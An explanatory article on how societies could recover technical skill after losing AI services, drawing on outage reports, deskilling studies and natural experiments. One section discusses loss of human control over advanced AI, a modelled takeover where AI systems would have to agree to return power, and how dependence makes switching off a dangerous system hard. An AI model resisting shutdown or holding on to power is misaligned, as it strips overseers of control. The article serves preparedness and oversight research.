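# Recovering technical capability without AI after the loss of AI infrastructure

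## What would it mean to lose AI, and what would remain?

Recovering technical capability without AI means doing technical work again after AI services have stopped. People would have to run and repair power grids, hospitals and factories, and replace what wears out, using only their own skill and ordinary tools. The question arises because organisations hand a growing share of this work to AI systems that mostly run in data centres they do not own. Nobody has yet lived through a large and lasting loss of AI, so the evidence comes from cases that only partly resemble one, such as short interruptions of AI services, measurements of how unused skills fade, hospitals that went back to paper after a cyberattack, and industries that had to relearn something they had given up.

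AI infrastructure is everything needed to provide AI services. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the text travels over a network to a data centre. There, a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers, runs on specialised chips that use a lot of power, and engineers keep the system running. The service stops if the network, model, chips, power or staff are unavailable for long.

Unassisted capability is what people can do, to a stated standard, with no AI help. A town's water works might deliver safe water around the clock with AI but for only six hours a day without it. Whether six hours meets the standard depends on what the town has decided it needs. Engineers call it degraded operation when they deliberately run a service at lower volume, speed or quality.

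### Four levels of capability

The water works also shows that whether people could manage without AI depends on what they need to do. Operating the plant means keeping the water clean with the existing equipment by reading gauges, setting the chlorine dose, and opening and closing valves. Repair means finding out why a pump has stopped and fixing it with the spare parts on hand. Rebuilding is a much bigger job, because a crew that has to replace the pump house or the control software needs suppliers, who need suppliers of their own. Design means creating something new, such as a treatment for a pollutant that the existing plant cannot remove.

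Fewer people can do each of these than the one before, but someone who can do a later one can't necessarily do the earlier ones. A programmer who could rewrite a plant's control software might well flood the filter beds on the first day of running it, while an operator with thirty years there may be unable to read the code. AI can also take over the levels unevenly. A plant whose crew still does everything by hand may depend on software that only an AI system has modified for years, so it would look safe until the first serious fault.

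Which levels of capability matter depends on how long AI is gone. For a few days, operating existing equipment is enough. Over several weeks, things break and people have to repair them. Over years, equipment reaches the end of its life and new problems arise, so a society that could only operate and repair would slowly decline.

### Outage, withdrawal and lasting loss

An outage lasts hours or days, until the provider restores the service. A faulty software update or a power failure can cause one. Only access to the service is lost, and staff can go back to doing the job with AI when it returns. The main questions are whether the work can wait and, if it can't, whether there is a fallback (the people, tools and procedures that take over when a system fails).

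A withdrawal is a loss of weeks or months for one organisation or country while AI still runs elsewhere. The usual cause would be a supplier or a government cutting off access, and something close to this happened in June 2026. The US government ordered the US company Anthropic to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it would disable both models for all customers, and later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the cut. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit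 its latest model to vetted partners.

A letter was enough to cut off access, even though every data centre, chip and cable still worked. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quoted a British member of parliament, Al Carns, on hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly losing access, and cited an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. At that week's G7 summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that American firms could lose value if they turned access off like a light switch (Newsday, 2026).

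The episode is weak evidence about life without AI, though. The two models had been on sale for only three days, so nobody had time to forget a skill or reorganise a department around them. Anthropic's other models stayed available, as did its competitors'. A writer at the hardware site ServeTheHome described a software project "stopped in its tracks" because the older models were much less accurate at it, but that disruption came from falling back to a worse AI rather than from having none. June 2026 showed how abruptly access can end, but it could not show what people can do unassisted, because hardly anyone had to work without AI.

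A lasting loss takes away most AI service for a year or more. War is one plausible cause, and it has already disabled data centres in one region. In March 2026 Iranian drones directly struck two data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that water used by fire crews did further harm (Fortune, 2026). Six months later the company said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that customers who had kept their data only in the Bahrain region lost it, as did those who had relied on one of the three zones in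 the Emirates.

These were general cloud sites, and data centres elsewhere kept running, so the case falls well short of a lasting loss of AI. It may also make rebuilding look harder than it is, since a company can choose to build new halls somewhere safer instead of repairing those in a war zone. But the case is too mild in another respect, because Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure for the year, by Haranas's account, and could buy from an intact chip industry. After a war that removed most of the world's AI capacity, companies might have neither that much money nor working chip suppliers.

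Governments or companies might also shut down most AI after a serious incident, such as a loss of human control over an advanced system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged them to prepare for such a loss of control.

What would still be there depends on the kind of loss:

| | Outage | Withdrawal | Lasting loss |
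|---|---|---|---|
| People | In post, with yesterday's skills | In post; some discover what they can no longer do | Still there, but many have changed trade and newcomers never learned the old way |
| Books and records | Intact | Intact, unless the same supplier also holds the files | Paper and local copies remain; files held only in a destroyed data centre are gone |
| Factories | Intact | Intact; lines that need AI slow down or stop | Standing, outside any war zone; lines that need AI require new controls or more hands |
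| Ordinary computers | Working | Working | Working until spare parts run out |
| Open-weight models on local machines | Usable | Usable, and an obvious substitute | Usable where someone saved the files and has suitable hardware; probably few new versions |

The open-weight models in the last row are AI models whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines, so no supplier can turn them off remotely. This makes them a good hedge against withdrawal. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, argued for something similar on a larger scale, saying that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models that run in smaller data centres. But a model that fits on an office machine generally does less than one that needs a data centre, and the machine wears out. If the loss came from a decision to stop using AI, people might have to stop using these models too. A firm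 that gets by on a local model is also still using AI, so its success doesn't show how well its staff would do without it.

### Neither a collapse nor a return to 2022

Most of that table is good news, which is why a lasting loss of AI should be distinguished from the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain the present global civilisation. It treats disruption and collapse as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. Losing AI would leave roads, courts, universities, power stations and ordinary software in place, and people ran all of these without modern AI within living memory.

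Losing AI could still lead to a loss of technical capability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society may keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but lose the ability to bring them to where they are needed. If AI had been scheduling freight, dispatching repair crews and ordering spare parts, this coordination would be the weak point in the first weeks, even if the warehouses were full.

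The world could not simply go back to 2022, the last year before AI chatbots came into wide use, because some of the people who did the work then have gone. Some have retired or moved to other trades, and where firms stopped hiring beginners, nobody has been trained to replace them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (May 2026) argues that firms that replace staff with AI gain in the short term but become fragile, because they also dismantle the training on which later skill depends. The way work is organized has changed too. Imagine an insurance office where forty clerks once handled claims and six now supervise an AI system that handles three times as many. Without the system, the office has six clerks, a growing backlog, and none of the forms and routines that the forty used. There is also no earlier state to go back to for systems that people never understood, such as software that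 an AI wrote and nobody read.

Three ideas help identify what has been lost in such cases. The first is deskilling, in which people lose proficiency in tasks they have handed to machines. A driver who has followed a satnav for ten years may no longer be able to cross their own city without it. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the older examples of archers whom gunpowder put out of work and scribes whom the printing press replaced. Few people missed the archers' skill because gunpowder remained available, but deskilling becomes dangerous when people might lose the machine they rely on.

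Supersession is AI doing work that no human expert was ever able to do. If every chess program vanished tonight, for example, the best players would be as good as they are now, but nobody could play as well as the programs did. Retraining couldn't close that gap, because no human ever had the skill. People would have to do without the result or find another way to get it. *Position*, a paper on strategic resilience for the machine-learning conference ICML, treats deskilling and supersession as two trends that compound each other. The border between them isn't always clear. Anthropic described Mythos 5, one of the two models withdrawn in June, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. By that description, a few people could still do the work, but too few to check the world's software.

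Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a beginner cannot learn this from a recipe that says "knead until smooth." Tacit knowledge leaves with the person who has it, so a company can lose the ability to do a job even if it keeps every manual. Studies have examined how far written records can make up for this loss.

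### Dependence and the off switch

Many researchers think people might have to turn off advanced AI because it has become dangerous. That makes preparing to lose AI different from preparing for a long power cut. In Nolan's article, Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure, as essential as electricity, but nobody expects to have to turn off the electricity because the electricity itself has become dangerous. If AI did become dangerous, it would matter a great deal whether people could bear to turn it off.

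Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a dangerous computer system often works, as people commonly assume, provided that they notice the danger in time, it sits in components they can reach, and stopping it does not create a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last condition. If hospitals, payments and freight all need the system, stopping it does immediate, visible harm, while the danger that prompted the decision may still be uncertain. An organisation can then have the legal authority and physical access to shut the system down and still not do it, because it has no workable alternative. They propose testing "whether delegation remains reversible in practice", which requires more than a formal right to take the work back.

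Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of group decisions in which AI systems gradually join or displace the human members. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), he gave several reasons why a loss of human control might be permanent. AI systems already in charge would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from every structure it had become part of would be very costly and complex. The last two reasons would apply even without a takeover, for example if somebody had good reason to stop a perfectly obedient system.

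None of these claims rests on measurement. Boudreaux described a hypothetical end state. Sienicki and Sienicki say the ability to intervene depends on six factors, including how far important functions rely on the system and whether independent fallback capacity exists, but they acknowledge that they quantify none of them. Under the June order, a government switched off two leading models in an evening and no disaster followed. This might count against the worry, but the models were three days old and had close substitutes. The company still protested that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases, and Macron pressed Washington not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. Much of that pressure was about fairness between countries rather than an inability to function, and it would hardly be weaker after ten years of reliance.

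Being able to work without AI is part of what makes an off switch usable, and people have to maintain that ability beforehand. *Position* calls the aim strategic resilience, which is a society's ability to keep power over critical systems relative to advanced AI. It proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve, one form of what may be called a capability reserve, meaning unassisted skill maintained before anyone needs it. The fallback also has to work independently of the systems it replaces. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery arrangements may rely on the same infrastructure that has failed. For example, an emergency manual stored only in the Bahrain data centres would have been lost along with everything else there.

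## How much do people and services already depend on AI?

Whether people could tolerate switching AI off depends partly on how much they rely on it now, which is hard to tell from how much they use it. A clerk who asks a chatbot for synonyms every day would barely notice losing it, while a shopkeeper who has never opened a chatbot may rely on AI for every card payment, because the bank uses a machine-learning model to check for fraud.

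Most American workers still make little deliberate use of AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of those in work did not use AI for their jobs as often as once a month. A third used it and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority, so a sudden loss of AI would at first hit a few well-paid people hardest, though others often have to wait for their decisions. These figures are the workers' own estimates, and they leave out people who rely on AI without deliberately using it.

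### The outages of September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error at OpenAI locked some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from about 7:43 Pacific time. Engineers put in a fix 34 minutes later, but error rates then rose again. Claude's problems, which Anthropic blamed on an infrastructure fault, were over by 9:16. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and their developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed them.

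The overlap between the outages matters more than their length, because the obvious protection against losing one provider is to keep an account with another. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis fault reached other companies. None of the providers has identified a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the failures were a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that outsiders cannot see. A hospital that buys from two AI companies may therefore not know whether both services depend on the same infrastructure.

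There is little record of what users did that morning. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India, but complaints don't show how people managed without it. There is better evidence from customer support. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, cites field evidence that support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system went down, presumably because they had learned from it while it worked. That is encouraging for jobs made up of short, similar conversations, but it may not hold for work that the AI does from start to finish.

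### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy went without ChatGPT for much longer, and researchers have far better data on what happened. On 31 March 2023 the government banned the chatbot over data privacy, and OpenAI cut off users in the country until 28 April. Users lost access to only this one service.

Two research teams treated the ban as a natural experiment, an event that happens to split people into an affected and an unaffected group. Both used activity records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how activity in Italy changed when the ban began, then subtracted the change over the same dates in similar countries to remove the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally.

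*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after. Its main measure was whether a user produced anything on a given day. Overall, the ban made no significant difference to output. But it reduced the chance that a user in Italy would close an "issue" (a bug report or request) on a given day by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%, a drop of roughly a third.

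Less experienced users (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later) did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and projects accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT often gave beginners code with errors they could not spot, but say it may just have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it, and counted the projects each user started and the changes each user saved or proposed. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, and had not fully recovered in that group four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced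 users showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer programming languages that were new to them, although the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

Bonabi and colleagues suggest that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied too short a period, but their own weekly figures count against this explanation. Output was already down 7.9% in the first week of the ban, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The difference in measures doesn't seem to matter much either. One team recorded whether people did anything and the other counted how much they did, but Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly the same result when they repeated their analysis with counts. Their result also held when they dropped each comparison country in turn.

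The two teams defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced half includes people with six years on GitHub, so its overall result could hide a loss among real newcomers. That still wouldn't explain why the group as a whole improved. It is still unclear whether the ban helped or hurt beginners.

The teams also disagree about which AI tools Italians could still use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues report that Bard didn't reach the EU until July 2023 and Claude didn't reach Europe until May 2024, which would rule this out, and their account looks more reliable. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as the programmer types, kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Italian web searches for VPNs, which can get around a national ban by hiding a user's location.

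Both studies therefore measured a partial loss, and they averaged it over everyone, including people who had never tried the product, which was then four months old. This pulls the measured effect towards zero. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across the research. Productivity gains from AI were 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, but generally lower in natural experiments. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that organisations struggle to fit AI into their work, but bans that some people evaded and averages that include non-users may also help to explain it.

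These results are now out of date. In 2023 a programmer asked ChatGPT a question, read the answer and pasted some of it into a file. In 2026 a programmer can give a whole task to an AI agent, which edits the files, runs the tests and often finishes the job alone. A programmer who loses an agent therefore has to do the work themselves, rather than just look up answers elsewhere.

### People who would rather not work without it

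In a South Korean study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to go without language models for four working days in a row. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. The researchers chose them because they depended on the tools, and seven normally used a model at least sixteen times a day.

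The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to ask a model something, at least five times a day, and sat for an hour's interview afterwards. All of them got through the four days, mostly by doing less. One student stopped polishing English emails to a professor, and others postponed tasks or gave them up. Several misjudged how long their work would take without help, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Web searches felt laborious and asking a colleague felt like an imposition, although two participants found people more helpful than the models once they asked.

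Participants also understood their work better when they had to build the reasoning themselves, and they felt that the results belonged to them. Oh and colleagues conclude that language models have become infrastructure, and that the gaps in people's work reflect routines built around instant help rather than personal failings or lost skill. The study had only ten volunteers, chosen for heavy use, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It is more useful for its account of what people give up, which is first quality and then anything that can wait.

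Some professional programmers are now so reluctant to work without AI that it has become harder to measure how AI affects their speed. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had earlier found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In February 2026 METR announced that the results were unreliable, mainly because more programmers were declining to take part (METR, 2026). They did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on projects they chose themselves. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

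For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each, with or without AI. The other two each take twenty hours by hand but only two with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, the remaining eight take 40 hours either way, and AI appears to save nothing.

METR measured a raw speedup of 18% for programmers who returned from the first experiment and 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

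People who refuse to work without AI may still be able to. These programmers had a median of ten years' experience, and nearly all of them could surely have done the tasks. METR thinks some were also put off by the pay, which had fallen from $150 an hour in the first experiment. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which suggests reluctance rather than inability. But the refusals make unassisted capability harder to measure, because the people who rely on AI most are the most likely to avoid any test that takes it away.

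### Software that people did not write

Programmers who lost AI would also be left with a lot of code that AI had written. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reported that monthly commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion about four months later. The traffic overwhelmed a component in one of GitHub's data centres and made several services inaccessible for more than seven hours.

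Engadget linked the growth to AI, but GitHub's published figures do not separate AI's commits from people's. In February METR put the share of commits made by Anthropic's Claude Code alone at about 4%. If AI made all of the 1.5 billion extra commits, it made at least half of the new total, but that is only an assumption. Commits can also range in size from one corrected comma to thousands of lines.

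Much of the code written with AI may never reach users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Judging by releases, losing AI would reduce the output of new software much less than the increase in coding activity suggests.

Two projects from 2026 show how quickly engineers can rewrite a large program with AI. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took eleven days with one engineer supervising Claude. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in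 about three and a half months. One engineer directed most of the work, with a team in support. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

By that rough estimate, a similar rebuild without AI would take three to seven times as long and need many more people. Both programs had earlier versions, so some engineers still know what the software is supposed to do, which would make it easier to maintain without AI than a program that AI designed from scratch. But nobody can read 535,000 lines closely in eleven days, so anyone repairing the new code without AI would depend on whatever records exist.

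### Which services would slow down and which would stop

The important distinction among uses of AI in hospitals, banks, power grids and transport is whether losing them would slow a service or stop it. The classification below is based on how each job works, not on trials.

| Use of AI | What would happen without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand and wind power | Grid operators use older forecasting methods and keep more generators on standby | Costs more, but the power stays on |
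| Drafting medical notes | Doctors type their own | Slows |
| Moving urgent scans to the front of the queue | Radiologists look for the urgent ones themselves | Slows, which is dangerous for a patient with a stroke |
| Checking card payments for fraud | Banks fall back on fixed rules, and either let more fraud through or refuse more honest customers | Continues, but less well |
| Driving a taxi with nobody at the wheel | The car has no driver to take over | Stops |
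| Answering customers at a firm that has no support staff left | Nobody replies | Stops |

Most of these uses would slow down without AI, because a person still does the central part of the job or an older method still exists. Others would stop because a company has removed the person. A firm that lets its staff go can therefore turn a slowdown into a stoppage, even if the technology hasn't changed.

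A service that slows down without AI can also stop if the loss lasts. Suppose a hospital receives 100 scans a day and its radiologists can read only 80 without AI. After a one-day outage, they have 20 scans to catch up on. After a month, the backlog is 600 scans, more than a week's work, and growing. The hospital then has to turn patients away, find more radiologists or decide which scans it can do without.

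The effect on these services also depends on how AI is lost. Fraud checks and driving software often run on a company's own computers or inside the vehicle, so the failures of September 2026 would not have affected them. A government ordering a general shutdown of AI would have to decide whether to include a bank's fraud model, and that decision would matter more to most people than losing any chatbot.

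NYU Tandon's *Research News* describes a method for finding such weak points in advance. Vedant Das Swain and Koustuv Saha propose that organisations pick a workplace that uses AI, imagine an event that removes the AI, such as a budget cut or a dispute with the supplier, and work through the aftermath. In one fictional example, a care home for elderly people can no longer afford the AI system that plans care and schedules staff. The workers struggle to reconstruct the old arrangement, which relied on spreadsheets, handwritten logs and employees' memories. The method gives no score or forecast, but it makes managers consider who would take over tasks such as scheduling immediately after the loss.

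Many services would stop for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2026 a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, and in the same week outages hit Microsoft 365 and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the failures, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. The failures show how many organisations stop when one shared digital system fails, even when that system is not AI.

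### Short losses, and people who learned first

The losses measured here were all short. The September outages lasted hours, the Korean study four days and the Italian ban four weeks. People can cope for that long by working late or leaving things undone, but they couldn't keep this up for a year. "I've been putting things off," said one of the Korean students, who planned to start on them when the study ended. In a lasting loss, those tasks would still need doing, with no known date for AI's return.

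Most of the people in these studies had also learned their work before AI could do it. METR's programmers had years of practice, and even the newest Italian users had had ChatGPT for only four months. Short experiments on what happens just after AI is removed have had mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people then solved fewer problems than those who had never had it, while *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. Neither result shows how well someone who has never done the job without AI would do it.

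Such people are now reaching the workplace. A student who started university in the autumn of 2023 has had a capable chatbot throughout their degree. The closest example in the studies is a 23-year-old undergraduate in Oh and colleagues' group, who had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. She said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

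## How fast do unused skills fade, and how fast do they return?

Someone who did a job by hand for ten years before handing it to AI may now be as unable to do it unaided as someone who never learned it. The experienced worker could probably regain the skill faster than the other could learn it. How long a recovery takes would therefore depend on how much skill people lose while machines do their work, how quickly they regain it, and how many never had it. Researchers have measured skill loss much more often than relearning.

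### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before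 the software arrived, and in 22.4% on the days without it in the three months after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

It would be surprising if doctors with 28 years' practice lost a fifth of their skill in three months, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate on days with AI, 25.3%, also suggests a change in patients, because it was lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. Lost skill doesn't easily explain a fall on days when the software was helping, although the difference could be chance.

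Budzyń and colleagues answer that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. They suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able. Doctors who stopped looking hard because they expected the software back might start again on learning that it is gone for good, while those who had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need practice.

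A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

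| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had lost it altogether. This would be very good news in a lasting loss of AI, but the evidence is thin. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little for its removal to matter much. The margin of error for their group also allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three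 of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after AI was removed.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms, and found that detection without AI did not decline. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This also casts doubt on the idea that doctors' unaided performance keeps declining for as long as they use AI on other days. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), but the hospital did not assign patients at random, and three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss.

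*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' diagnoses. Of its nine main sources, only the Polish study tested for lost unassisted skill. Sánchez concluded that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. The Norwegian and Japanese results also make the Polish figure seem less likely to apply generally. But all three studies concern a mild form of dependence. The doctors still steered the camera, looked at the screen and removed the growths themselves, so they got much more practice than people who hand over a whole job.

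### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have long handed much of their work to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off.

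The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. While arriving at an airport with both systems off, they strayed from the assigned course on one of 48 legs. They had far more trouble with the mental tasks that the computers normally handled, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next step and noticing that an instrument had failed. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently, they missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five of 32 occasions, and the average miss on those five was about 4,700 feet.

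Casner and colleagues compare this with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The trainees' physical control held up well, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. A review of research on skill decay by Arthur and colleagues (1998) found the same pattern more widely. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises the review as finding that unused skills fade faster when they depend on thinking or accuracy than when they are physical.

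This is bad for people who hand work to AI, because AI mostly takes over thinking. An electrician who relied on AI to diagnose faults could probably still wire a switchboard years later, but might no longer be able to work out why it keeps tripping.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on a single day, so they could not show that anyone had got worse. A certification standard can partly substitute for an earlier score, since every airline pilot must once have met it. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. That result looks worse than the one from the 747 simulator, where control skills were mostly intact. One possible reason is that Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet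 from an altitude.

Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. According to Gan and Gan's summary, recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommended extra training for long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month, or moving them more often between long and short routes.

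The study compared different pilots and did not follow anyone through a recovery. If recent practice matters as much as the comparison suggests, a few weeks of it might restore much of a rusty pilot's skill. However, pilots who often fly by hand may have been better at it to begin with.

### Getting a skill back

Relearning usually takes less time than learning did. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus demonstrated this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables, letting himself forget them and memorising them again in less time. In 1984, Harry Bahrick reported that people still remembered some of their school Spanish up to fifty years later. Remembering syllables and vocabulary is very different from running a power station, but these results suggest that someone who can no longer do a task may still relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it.

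Rules for technical work give a rough idea of what regulators think a short lapse requires. Gan and Gan note that a reactor operator in the United States who has worked too few shifts in a quarter must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking charge again. But the rule applies to people who have missed a few months and still take an operating test every year. The 40 hours is a legal minimum that isn't based on measurements of how fast operators relearn, so it can't simply be scaled up to someone who last ran a plant ten years ago.

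A skill may be harder for an organisation to recover than for its individual members. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that lost its automation software and had to recover the work. Citing their research, Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that managers often expect human ability to return naturally once a system is gone. They may instead find that they lack skilled staff, tacit knowledge has left with former employees, and those who remain no longer trust their own judgement. An accountant who remembers how to value a machine by hand still needs to know where the firm keeps its records and who used to check the result.

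One firm's experience is not enough to establish how long such a recovery usually takes, and few other firms have left any record. Amazon, for example, developed an AI tool for rating job applicants between 2014 and 2017, then dropped it because it was biased against women. Recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, but Frimpong found no independently verified account of how it affected their judgement afterwards. Journalists investigated why the tool failed, and Amazon has disclosed no review of its own. Companies could provide this evidence cheaply by testing their staff when they drop a system and again a few months later.

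### Skills that people never learned

Someone who has never done a task has nothing to relearn. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had used GPT-4 freely in four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had not used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the harm. The students who used GPT-4 freely probably scored lower because they had let it do the exercises they were supposed to learn from, not because they had forgotten anything.

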